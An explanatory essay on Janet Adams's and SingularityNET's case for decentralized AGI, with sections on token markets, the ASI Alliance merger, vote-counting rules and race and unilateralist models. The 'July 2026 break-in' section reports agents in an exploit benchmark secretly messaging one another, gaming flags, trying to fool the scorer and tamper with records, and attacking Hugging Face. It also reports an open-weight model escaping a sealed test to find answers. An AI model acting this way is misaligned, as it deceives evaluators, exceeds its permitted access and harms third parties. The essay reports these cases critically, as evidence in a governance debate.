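# Janet Adams's case for decentralized AGI against control by a few large firms

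## Adams, SingularityNET and what decentralization means

Janet Adams is the chief operating officer of SingularityNET, a project that runs an online market for AI services and does research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Adams argues that AGI would be dangerous in the hands of a few companies, an army or one government. She proposes instead an open network that a large community builds and governs, so that many people share the control and the wealth.

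Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. There is no agreed test for it. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and no single party can rewrite. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. People use tokens to pay for services and often to vote. "Big Tech" is Adams's name for the large companies that lead AI development, such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

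In a 2023 interview with Silicon Luxembourg, Adams said that a decentralized AGI running on a blockchain would reduce Big Tech's power over AI development and widen access to the technology and the money it makes. Adams also hoped that a large community with democratic voting rights would "curtail the ethical concerns about AI". This hope needs separate support because it is about how AGI behaves rather than who benefits from it, and a widely shared system could still behave badly.

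### From banking to SingularityNET

Adams spent about 20 years in banking before working on AGI. AIIA's speaker biography, *Janet Adams*, lists posts at HSBC, RBS and Barclays, and then at the British bank TSB as head of risk and controls and head of AI for business banking. Adams told Leah Waters in *SingularityNET COO Champions Decentralization to 'Win the Artificial General Intelligence Race'* that the earlier work was first on $200 million technology projects across 70 markets and then on regulation, as HSBC's global head of conduct. In banking, "conduct" means how a firm treats its customers. Adams said the job taught the importance of serving customers and not taking advantage of them.

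The same concern appears in Adams's early work on AI. As TSB's head of AI, Adams told a London banking conference that the AI itself made up 10% of an AI project and was "the easy bit", while data made up 40% and regulatory risk the other 50%, according to Finextra's *AI is the new electricity*. From 2017 to 2019, Adams studied for a master's degree in AI at the University of Essex. The dissertation dealt with explainability and accountability, and compared algorithms for nine uses of AI in banking. Explainability means that a person can find out why a system reached its decision, such as why it turned down a loan.

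In a related conference paper from this period, *A Type-2 Fuzzy Logic Approach to Explainable AI for regulatory compliance*, Adams and Hagras (2020) proposed a method based on fuzzy logic. Fuzzy logic suits this purpose because it uses rules that people can read ("if debt is high and income is low, then risk is high") and treats "high" and "low" as matters of degree. Adams was also promoting a "conduct framework" for AI in finance. The listing for a June 2019 talk, Intelligent Automation Network's *Janet Adams*, shows that Adams meant rules for judging whether an AI tool is explainable and suitable enough for a particular use. A later biography, Mondo.NYC's *Janet Adams*, credits Adams with the industry's first such framework, though a speaker's biography is weak evidence that it was the first.

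Adams came across the work of Ben Goertzel, SingularityNET's co-founder, in 2018 and joined the project in 2021. In TechRound's *Founder of the Week*, Adams explained that the move was motivated by the project's mission to stop AI from "becoming monopolised or misused", which matched values Adams already held. Adams described leaving a hierarchical, risk-averse institution for a start-up with a flat structure, and having to shift from "governance to innovation".

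Adams's years in banking help explain why her case for decentralized AI focuses so much on fairness and oversight. A bank's conduct officer asks every day whom a system serves, whether anyone can explain what it does, and who checks it. But that officer works under an outside regulator that can legally fine the bank. In Adams's plan for AGI, much of the checking falls to the community that builds and uses the system, and that community needs a source of authority to do it.

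### The marketplace

Goertzel, an AI researcher, and David Hanson, a robot maker, founded SingularityNET in 2017 and funded it by selling tokens to the public. Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017) reports that Hanson's humanoid robot Sophia announced the sale at a technology conference in Lisbon. From the start, the token, then named AGI, let holders buy AI services and take part in governing the project.

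The sale took less than 60 seconds and brought the total raised to $36 million, according to a company press release reprinted by FinSMEs (2017). More than 20,000 people had registered, with requests worth $361 million, about ten times SingularityNET's limit. Identity checks and other screening cut the pool to 5,000. The company promised these buyers an open market for AI and, in the long term, a coordinated AGI that would form within it from the services traded there.

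For example, a developer who has written a program that translates speech can offer it on the market by running it on a server alongside a small piece of connecting software called a daemon. The developer then publishes the service in a registry, a public list on the blockchain, where customers can find it. Customers still need a way to pay a developer they don't know.

SingularityNET handles payment through an escrow contract, a program on the blockchain that holds customers' money. A customer deposits tokens in it and then opens a payment channel to the translation service, which sets aside a sum that only this developer can draw on until an expiry date. When the customer sends a request, the daemon checks that the customer has authorized payment, passes the request to the translation program, and returns the answer. The developer collects the tokens from the channel. Channels suit very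 small payments because the blockchain does not have to record every call separately. An example in a SingularityNET tutorial uses a deposit of one hundred-millionth of a token.

A program can also be a customer. The translation program could call a speech-recognition service that someone else had listed and pay for it in the same way. The founders imagined many narrow programs combining like this into something more general.

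The blockchain holds only the list of services and the money, while the AI runs on ordinary servers. A later SingularityNET project, ASI:Chain, is meant to bring AI programs onto the blockchain itself. Customers get free trial calls and can then pay in tokens or in ordinary money through PayPal, according to SoftwareOne's product listing, *AI Platform*. The token was called AGIX by 2023, but the marketplace now takes FET, according to Alchemy's *SingularityNET*, a directory entry from 2026. FET is the token of the ASI Alliance, which SingularityNET formed with other blockchain projects in 2024.

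In a 2023 interview with The Cryptonomist, Adams argued that developers need such a market because new ideas seldom begin in Big Tech. She said they come from "visionaries, academics and students", who lack the money to develop them at scale. In her account, large companies then buy or copy the ideas and often turn them into products designed primarily for profit. Developers with a good idea can take a job at a large company, sell the idea to one, or found a start-up. The marketplace also lets them keep their work and charge for its use.

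This is a sensible argument about selling AI, but it is weaker on the cost of making it. Adams said in the same interview that AI development is "resource heavy" and that often only large organizations can undertake it at scale. A student can sell a finished program on a marketplace but first needs computers to train it, and the marketplace doesn't help with that until sales come in. Sales were also in doubt. The interviewer remarked that the marketplace seemed "not so busy", and Adams replied by describing its potential, without giving figures for its use.

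### Goertzel's older case

The idea of an AI network without an owner is Goertzel's, and it is older than blockchains. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) mainly describes the design of an AI system, but it also includes Goertzel's recollections of how the project began. In 1995 Goertzel, still too young to be US president, put up a web page announcing a future run for the office on a "decentralizationist" platform. Later that decade Goertzel worked on Webmind, a plan to run large numbers of cooperating AI programs across the internet. Goertzel recalls thinking even then that control of such a system would have to be decentralized, to keep early AGI away from "centralized entities with narrow goals".

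Goertzel was recalling this almost 30 years later, and he admits that the book *Creating Internet Intelligence*, which set out the Webmind idea, did not stress the politics. The technical plan failed because the computers and networks of the time could not support it. Goertzel's team moved to a more conventional design and released large parts of it in 2008 as OpenCog.

Goertzel gives the economic half of the argument in a newspaper essay, *The crusade against the oligopolies*, which borrows a piece of game theory from Per Molander's book *The Anatomy of Inequality*. Molander finds that when people repeatedly bet against one another, those who can afford occasional losses win more on average. Suppose a bet costs $1,000 and pays back $3,000 half the time, for an average gain of $500. Someone with $100,000 can take it repeatedly and will almost certainly come out ahead. Someone with only $1,000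 has an even chance of losing everything on the first try, and may reasonably refuse. Even if nobody cheats, the richer player gets richer, can afford still larger bets, and in the end owns nearly everything.

Goertzel thinks this explains how a handful of advertising companies came to dominate AI research and to hire so many of the people with doctorates in it. If that is right, the companies' good intentions would not prevent the concentration. Goertzel proposes building a network "that nobody owns and controls", with its own forms of money, and letting a very large number of people steer it democratically. Goertzel cites as precedents the open internet and Linux, the free operating system that competed with corporate rivals.

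The same mechanism works on tokens, because the richer player can still make the larger bets. Goertzel says so in the essay, complaining that a few technically inferior cryptocurrencies, controlled by a fairly small number of parties, have captured most of the market. Goertzel is also less enthusiastic about decentralization than the word "crusade" suggests, writing that it is "not intrinsically a good thing" and can work better or worse than centralization depending on the circumstances. Goertzel observes that models of token economies rarely work out as expected once real people and businesses are involved.

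The main parts of the case were in place before Adams arrived. SingularityNET (2019) declared in its second white paper that the benefits of AI should not go only to "a small set of powerful institutions". Adams credits Goertzel with the vision, and told Waters that the chief operating officer at SingularityNET is responsible for everything except the AGI research. Adams adds the emphasis on fair treatment and built-in checks, as well as the public advocacy. The two are easy to confuse in print, since several answers under Adams's name in the Cryptonomist interview are written from the perspective of an AI researcher building OpenCog Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, a description that fits Goertzel.

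### Four things that can be decentralized

When Waters asked Adams what "decentralized AI" means, she described AI that has a broad, open community around it and is not primarily owned or controlled by companies like OpenAI or Microsoft. In it, "everything is open source, built by contributors, and governed by the community itself". This definition treats code, ownership and decisions as going together, and it leaves out the computers that the AI runs on. In practice, a project can decentralize any one of these four and leave the others under the control of a few people or companies.

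Code is the easiest to spread. Anyone may read, run and change open-source software. With modern AI models, though, the program matters less than the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine what it can do. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. OpenCog's code is open, but that did little to widen who developed or controlled the project. Goertzel and colleagues report that a small group of developers around SingularityNET and a related company did most of the work on Hyperon, "in a somewhat insular manner", although they published the result. Goertzel says the earlier OpenCog "pretty much failed" to attract a large community. Outsiders who disliked the project's direction could take the code and leave, which is a real check on whoever runs a project, but they had no vote on what the original team did next.

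Computing is decentralized when the machines doing the work belong to many different people. Bittensor, a network that Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded in 2019, links such machines and pays their owners in its own token for the machine learning they contribute. Decentralizing the computing does not by itself decentralize anything else. A company could rent a hundred thousand home computers, train a model on them, and remain the model's only owner. Conversely, some companies train a model in their own data centers and then let anyone download the weights.

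Developers who list AI services on SingularityNET's marketplace keep ownership of them and receive the income. They can also keep their code secret, because customers send requests and get answers without seeing the program. This is almost the opposite of Hyperon, where the code is public and a small group does the work. People who bought tokens in 2017 got a means of payment and a say in governance, but not ownership of the AI services on the network.

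Decision-making is the hardest part to decentralize, and it matters most to Adams's argument, which is about control. Somebody has to choose what to build, whom to hire, what to spend and when to switch a system off. Under SingularityNET's early arrangement, token holders were to make most of the major governance decisions, while the SingularityNET Foundation, the body set up to build and supervise the network, kept "high-level stewardship" and daily management, according to Built on Cardano's *Singularity Net*. Such projects usually use token voting, which in its simplest form gives someone with a thousand tokens a thousand times as many votes as someone with one.

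A single product can be open in one layer and controlled in another. SingularityNET keeps its registry, the public list of services on the blockchain, separate from the marketplace website where most customers would look for a service. According to IQ.wiki, this separation allows the registry to be fully decentralized while the marketplace complies with regulations. A service could therefore be listed in the registry but missing from the marketplace.

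## The 2023 warning about who owns AGI, and whether spreading control makes it safer

Adams made the case about control in several 2023 interviews, including those with Silicon Luxembourg, Decrypt and, in Dubai, Cointelegraph. Across them, she warned that a few people would take the profits if Big Tech owned AGI, that military ownership could lead to a war that threatens humanity's survival, and that a single government owning it would gain more power than any before it.

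Laid out in steps, her argument for an open network is:

1. AGI will bring enormous wealth and power to whoever controls it.
2. If nothing changes, control will go to a few large companies, a military or one government.
3. Any of these owners would use AGI for its own ends, at other people's expense.
4. A worldwide community that builds, governs and trains AGI in the open would serve much broader interests.
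5. AGI is therefore safer if such a community controls it.

In this argument, the danger comes mostly from whoever owns the AGI. The argument depends on the AGI doing roughly what its controllers want, because replacing bad controllers with good ones wouldn't help if neither could control it.

### What Adams expects of the machine

When Silicon Luxembourg asked how SingularityNET would balance ethics with winning the AI race, Adams gave three reasons to expect the machine itself to behave ethically. She said the project's algorithms are "ethical by design", meaning their makers intend them to benefit humanity. She also said its neuro-symbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit logic and stored knowledge, are explainable, so developers can program in the right ethics and the system can check itself against a model of the world. Finally, she said a training layer on the blockchain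 will let millions of people teach the system many different ethical views.

Good intentions are the weakest of these, since every AI company would claim them. Explainability is more useful, because a developer who can see why a system made a choice has some chance of correcting it. Checking itself against a model of the world mainly helps a system get its facts right. A program can correctly predict that a transfer will empty a customer's account and still make the transfer. Training by millions of people could make the system's values less narrow, but someone still has to decide how to combine conflicting answers and what to do about people who give harmful ones on purpose.

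Adams concedes that nobody can fully predict an AGI smarter than people, and hopes that it will see humans as its ancestors. In October 2025 she relayed Goertzel's estimate that there is a 0% chance of a "Terminator" scenario, in which machines turn on humanity. These views are hard to reconcile, because nobody can rule out the worst behavior of a system they can't fully predict. Goertzel has since sounded less certain. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), he still calls the claim that AGI would kill everyone "extremely incorrect", but finds it reasonable to say that there is a lot of uncertainty, that the risks are real, and that developers are not taking enough care.

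### Evidence that ownership matters

People with no connection to SingularityNET share the fear of concentrated control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup normally fails if enough soldiers refuse to follow the plotters' orders or enough officials refuse to keep the state running, but AI that can do their jobs would remove this check.

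They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power gradually. These scenarios involve the same companies, militaries and governments that Adams fears, but the proposed remedies are more modest than hers. They include audits for hidden loyalties, sharing the most advanced systems with several parties, and government purchases from more than one supplier. None of these measures requires giving the public a model to download.

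Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has a similar worry, based on economics, in *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay in Windows on Theory. More computing, data and power make AI more intelligent, so the best systems keep getting bigger and more expensive. The few parties that can afford them may capture all the value they create. Barak worries that concentrated power could be the "default path", though he thinks people and legislators can still choose otherwise. He also rejects the idea that safety requires putting a government or a careful laboratory in charge, noting that governments used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorism, to justify taking away freedoms.

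All this supports Adams's view of the owners. But Barak's list of parties that might end up with too much power includes the AI itself, and hers does not.

### The July 2026 break-in

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why that entry belongs on the list. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) can exploit known software flaws. To pass, each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data from inside the software it was attacking. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

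OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared system for installing software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking. They held back because they assumed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, but OpenAI had not set up that check. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with the records. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

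Part of this supports Adams, because a private company ran the experiment, another organization suffered the attack, and outsiders learned the details largely because the company let them in. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had two staff members and a contractor on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, and it praises the company's openness. It also acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its editing.

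The rest of the story counts against her case. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack or stood to profit from it, and the agents joined in even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. This kind of behavior isn't limited to closed models, either. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, escaped a sealed-off test environment and went online to find a benchmark's answers. OpenAI, which keeps its best models private, and Moonshot, which publishes its weights, have both had models break out of a test to cheat on it.

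Changing the owner would therefore not solve this problem, and a decentralized network could make it harder to investigate. OpenAI was able to give METR over a thousand transcripts, and even those missed some of the agents' communication. If the agents had been running on machines owned by thousands of people, there might have been no comparable records to hand over.

### Releases that cannot be undone

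Critics of open AI raise several further doubts about spreading control as a remedy. They discuss open models or competition between developers in general, and none mentions Adams by name.

The most immediate doubt is that spreading control makes misuse harder to stop. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an abusive customer's account or add a new safeguard overnight, but it loses most of that control once people download the weights. It takes only a few bad users to cause harm, and a model downloaded by a million people would have a thousand dishonest users even if 99.9% were honest.

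A developer can act on this before publishing a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company released the model through its own apps in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by November 4. During development, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

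The filtering worked, but its effect was small compared with the model's overall progress. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test. Without the filtering, the score would have risen by about 57 points, and the filtering reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the missing material back in.

Moonshot says it aims not to push the frontier of hacking ability with an open release. This standard depends on what other developers' models can do, so it will permit more as they advance. By Moonshot's own figures, an open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% and the best closed models scored higher still. K3.1 Pro therefore met the standard while giving the public a far better hacking tool than Moonshot's previous model.

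Safeguards meant to make a model refuse harmful requests are another option, but they had already failed on Kimi K3. Government evaluators found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, TechInformed reports. In tests by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 scored 32% on a hacking benchmark, higher than any earlier open-weight model in the comparison. It still failed to gain full control in any of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. K3 failed these tasks because of its limited skill, not its safeguards, and a developer cannot count on the next model having the same limits.

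Defenders of open models reply that the same skills help people protect themselves. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This is a serious point, because a hospital or a small company can run such a model without sending its code to anyone. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while a defender still needs somebody to write and install the repair, and nobody is doing that work for neglected systems.

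The other main benefit is outside scrutiny. METR needed an invitation to study OpenAI's agents, but any researcher with enough computing power can test a downloaded model and publish the results without asking permission. As a middle course, a developer can let outsiders work on safety and examine its plans while keeping the weights private. This would answer much of Adams's complaint about secrecy but leave the final decisions with the company.

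### Five parties and one release

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show mathematically that if any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, such as releasing a system, the group will take it more often than it should, even if every member wants only the common good. The member who most overestimates the benefits goes ahead, even when the others rightly decide against it.

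Suppose, for illustration, that five parties are deciding whether to release a model that is in fact dangerous, and that each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If only one of them owns the model, the chance of a mistaken release is 10%. If the five decide by majority vote, at least three must be wrong, which has a chance of about 0.9%. But if each has a copy and can release it alone, the model stays private only if all five judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of a mistaken release is about 41%.

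Adding parties does not solve the problem, even if each one is careful. If a hundred parties each have a 1% chance of releasing the model in error, the chance that at least one releases it is 63%.

These figures assume that the parties err independently, which in practice they often would not. They may rely on the same flawed safety test, or own the same token and all expect to gain from the release. In the table's middle column, there is a 50% chance that all five share a single judgment; otherwise they judge independently. In the last column, they always share one judgment.

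| Who can release the model | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single owner | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of five | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 25% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the case for voting, but they also reduce the extra danger of letting anyone act. If all five parties always think alike, their number makes no difference. A community vote therefore adds safety only to the extent that voters can reach different conclusions, which also depends on how a project distributes its votes.

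Adams proposes spreading both decision-making and the technology itself, but these goals conflict. A vote can prevent a bad first release. Once the code and weights are public, though, a later vote to stop using or changing them binds only the people who choose to obey it. People can take the code and leave, which protects a community from a bad leader but also lets a reckless minority ignore a good decision.

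Concentrated control can also keep useful models from the public. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede history does not clearly support their advice to defer to the group. The same illustration shows why. Suppose that the model is safe and useful, and that each party has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. A single owner would then suppress it 10% of the time. If any one of five independent parties can release it, it is suppressed only if all five make the mistake, which happens once in 100,000 cases. This fits Adams's complaint that large companies decide which ideas reach the public. It is a good argument for letting people act alone when mistakes are easy to correct, but a much weaker one when the mistake is releasing a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

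### More racers, and nobody to sign

An open network would also add another competitor to the race for AGI. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Teams differ in skill, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. The fewer precautions the winner took, the greater the chance of disaster. In this model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

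Hostility between the teams has a similar effect, because a team that dreads a rival's victory will accept more risk to prevent it. This is awkward for Adams, because the more firmly a community believes that AGI in Big Tech's hands would be a catastrophe, the stronger its reason to cut corners to finish first. The model also suggests that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and open development gives them that information. The model is very simplified, with no regulators or public pressure, so it shows how a race could go wrong but not how likely that is.

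The obvious way out of a race is an agreement to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably, and in November OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits of their own. A handful of companies can at least sign such an agreement and check on one another, but nobody can sign for everyone in an open network. The SingularityNET Foundation could promise to pause its own work, but not that strangers who had copied the code would pause theirs.

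Agreement among a few companies is far from certain either. Goertzel recounts that the White House pushed back against Amodei's proposal and Beijing denounced it as fearmongering. He also distrusts the motives behind it, writing that "sincere worry is thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". The suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown can protect whoever is ahead. Writing from outside the blockchain world, Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked for a slower pace. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

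Karpf's question points towards public regulation, which is compatible with Adams's fears about who might own AGI. A government can regulate AI companies without owning AGI, much as a financial regulator sets rules for banks without owning them.

We also can't judge whether a warning is true from the self-interest of the people giving it. Goertzel leads a project that competes with the companies asking for a slowdown, so he has his own reasons to oppose one, and he admits that he shares the same mixture of motives to some extent. He also questions the idea of getting AGI into "the right hands". He argues that any person, company, nation or group of humans and AIs can come to behave harmfully, usually when struggling with others over limited resources. This is a good reason to distrust all three of the owners Adams fears, but it applies equally to an open community that has to compete with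 them for money and computing power.

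## The 2024 alliance and the question of who votes

In 2024 SingularityNET allied with two other blockchain projects to try to build a community large enough to compete with Big Tech. Fetch.ai makes software agents that trade and negotiate for their owners, and Ocean Protocol runs a market for data. Fetch.ai announced the plan on March 27 in *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024). The founders said the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, were too great for a few to control. They promised researchers, companies and governments an alternative to Big Tech that would not lock them in.

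### Merging three tokens

The main practical step was to replace the three projects' tokens with a single one called ASI. Holders of Fetch.ai's token, FET, would get one ASI for each FET, while holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN would get about 0.43 ASI for each token. Former FET holders would have about 44% of the merged supply, AGIX holders 33% and OCEAN holders 23%, so no community would have a majority. In practice, FET became the shared token and most exchanges kept its old name, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. CUDOS, a project that rents out computing power, joined in September 2024.

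The founders said all three communities would vote on the merger. Fetch.ai held three votes. The first, on turning FET into ASI, passed with 99.81% of the tokens cast, according to Valopers' *ASI-01* (2024), a public record of the ballot. Turnout was 44.81%, above the required 40%. Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) and *ASI-03* (2024) record more than 99.5% in favor and turnout just under 44% for the votes on bringing in AGIX and OCEAN.

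These percentages count tokens, so they don't show how many people voted. They also leave out many tokens, because blockchains of Fetch.ai's type count only "staked" tokens, which holders have locked up to help secure the network. The 247.5 million FET cast in the first vote were 44.81% of about 552 million, but there were about 1.15 billion FET in all, so the "yes" votes represented about a fifth of all FET. Holders usually assign their staked tokens to an operator, who votes with them unless the holder votes personally. Operators may therefore have cast many of the "yes" votes for owners who never read the proposal.

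SingularityNET's rules required a supermajority, according to Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the merger. CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reports that a "significant majority" voted in favor, but gives no percentage or turnout. Ocean, which had already given up control over issuing its token, said it didn't need a vote and held none. In *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), Ocean's co-founder Bruce Pon welcomed the other two communities' approval.

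### Food, data and people without tokens

At a conference in Panama that month, Adams argued that AGI could benefit everyone by allocating the world's resources better than people do. As an example of poor allocation, she said that 25,000 people die of hunger every day while others waste food. She added that AGI would have to be trained on data that represents the whole world, not just the top 1%.

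Her figure comes to about 9 million deaths a year. United Nations officials have used it since the 2000s for deaths from hunger "and related causes", such as infections in people weakened by malnutrition. Child deaths have fallen considerably since then, so the current number is probably lower. She is also right about the waste, as the UN estimated in 2024 that households, shops and restaurants throw away about a fifth of the food available to consumers.

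Better predictions could reduce some of this waste, because a shop that knows what it will sell can order less. But people mostly go hungry because they can't afford food or because war cuts them off from it. Even if an AGI made an excellent plan for moving surplus grain to a famine, someone would still have to pay for the grain and get it through any fighting.

Representative data would help with a different problem. A system trained mostly on the lives of rich people may lack information about what a farmer in Malawi needs, or may give bad advice in the farmer's language. Broader data could correct that, but wouldn't determine how people use the system. A lender with good data on poor borrowers can use it to offer fairer loans or to identify who will accept a higher price.

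Adams's claim also depends on the benefits reaching people who hold no tokens. Token holders gain if the network succeeds and the token's price rises. Other people may gain from free software or cheaper services, but people who can't afford food are unlikely to buy AI services. The network could, for instance, set aside a tenth of every payment for food aid, but under token voting the holders would have to approve this, partly at their own expense.

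### What the holders decide

The alliance's founding paper gave token holders a vote on adding new projects, increasing the token supply and changing the constitution of the governing council, according to Mayer Brown. Each change needed the support of two-thirds of the council and a majority vote of the holders, and then all three foundations behind the projects had to ratify it.

The proposed council had four members: Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Pon and Trent McConaghy from Ocean. A two-thirds majority required three votes, so any two members could block a change. The council could put other important questions to the holders but didn't have to.

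The foundations kept their own leaders, staff and money. Holders therefore had a say over the number of tokens but no guaranteed vote on the decisions that matter most for safety: which AI to build, how thoroughly to test it, and when to release it or switch it off. A majority vote can prevent a mistaken release, as in the earlier five-party example, but only if the release comes to a vote.

Token holders also had little legal protection. Company directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own, but Mayer Brown points out that the council and foundations owed token holders no such duty. It adds that a few people who hold the keys to a shared digital wallet often control a blockchain organization in practice, and they may have no legal duty to follow its members' votes.

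SingularityNET had asked its holders about major changes before. A proposal to move from the Ethereum blockchain to Cardano passed with over 90% support, according to AMBCrypto's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano*. SingularityNET also invited members to a call about electing a Supervisory Council, to discuss the council's responsibilities, its members' pay and terms, and how to vote. Adams says she invented a decentralized management system based on "pods" inside the organization, but the system covers how staff work together and gives outsiders no vote.

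The merger made SingularityNET's own votes harder to organize. After AGIX holders swapped their tokens for the shared one, a token no longer showed which project its owner had joined. Mayer Brown asked how each foundation would identify its own members, and the alliance had not yet said. If everyone with the shared token could vote on SingularityNET's affairs, its original supporters would have only about a third of the votes.

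### Large holders and speculators

Critics say that large holders dominate token votes, and that people who bought tokens hoping to resell them at a profit are a poor choice to steer AGI. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) reviews ten tokens, including FET, AGIX, OCEAN and Bittensor's TAO, to see whether they really decentralize AI. It draws on the projects' own white papers and earlier research to compare each token's blockchain, purpose and business model, and where the AI runs.

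Mafrur found that almost all the projects run their AI off the blockchain, as SingularityNET's marketplace does. The main exception, Cortex, has few users. When the AI runs off the blockchain, customers have to trust that a service ran the model they paid for. Holding the payment in escrow reduces the risk of fraud but can't prove that an answer is right. Mafrur concludes that many projects seem to copy centralized AI services and add token payments and voting.

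Mafrur describes adoption of SingularityNET as "gradual yet steadily expanding", but also says that it and Ocean have limited traction and modest usage, and that many of their offerings differ little from what is available elsewhere. Mafrur doesn't measure who owns the tokens or how their owners vote, so the review doesn't show whether a few large holders control the outcome of votes.

Mafrur cites research showing that AI-related tokens rose after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, with peak gains of more than 41% within two weeks. ChatGPT is a closed product from OpenAI, one of the companies that decentralized AI projects aim to challenge. Its release didn't make the decentralized networks any more useful, so many of the buyers were probably speculating on public excitement about AI.

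SingularityNET's side replies that speculators may dominate at first, but people who depend on the services will eventually outnumber them as the network grows. That could happen, but the token's design makes it harder, so growth in use would not automatically give users more power. People who buy tokens to pay for a translation give up their votes when they spend the tokens, while investors keep both. Customers who pay through PayPal never need to hold tokens.

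### Three ways to count a vote

A hypothetical network has ten members and 1,000 tokens. An investment fund owns 550 tokens and has contributed no work. Three developers own 100 each and have done most of the building. Six users own 25 each and have helped with testing. Goertzel has proposed weighting votes by contribution, so in this example each developer gets 30 points and each user gets 5. The table shows each group's share of the vote under three rules.

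| Group | One token, one vote | One person, one vote | Weighted by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| Three developers | 30% | 30% | 75% |
| Six users | 15% | 60% | 25% |

Each rule gives a different group a majority. If the users want six more months of safety testing and the other two groups want to launch, the users win only under one person, one vote.

That rule is hard to apply on a blockchain, because one person can open many accounts. If the fund opened 20 accounts, it would have 20 of the 29 votes. The network could prevent this by checking everyone's identity, as SingularityNET did for its 2017 token sale, but then somebody has to run the checks. Token voting avoids the problem, since splitting 550 tokens among 20 accounts still gives 550 votes.

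Another option is to count the square root of each member's tokens, which reduces the advantage of large holders. The fund would then have 28% of the vote. But if it split its tokens among 22 accounts of 25 each, its share would rise to 65%, so this rule needs identity checks too.

Goertzel's rule would keep a passive investor from buying control, and it would reward people who know the system well. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a contribution. Giving a developer six times as many points as a tester is a political choice, and whoever makes it largely decides who wins. Developers may also be the people most eager to release what they have built. Under all of these rules, people outside the network have no vote, even though AGI would affect them too.

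Goertzel has conceded that decentralized Somalia was worse governed than centralized Finland. Although Finland's government is centralized, voters can remove it and courts can rule against it. A network that spreads power among many token holders may have neither safeguard.

### Ocean leaves

In her 2025 interview with TechRound, Adams said the alliance had confirmed her belief that decentralization and cooperation "aren't at odds". She quoted the saying that people who want to go far should go together, and called the alliance "proof of that in action". She still counted Ocean as a member at the time.

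Ocean left on October 9, 2025. According to The Block, it said its funding was secure and that it would use part of its profits to buy back and destroy OCEAN tokens. The founders had promised that members of the community could leave at any time. But the remaining directors said in ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD* that Ocean appeared to have broken its contract with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET.

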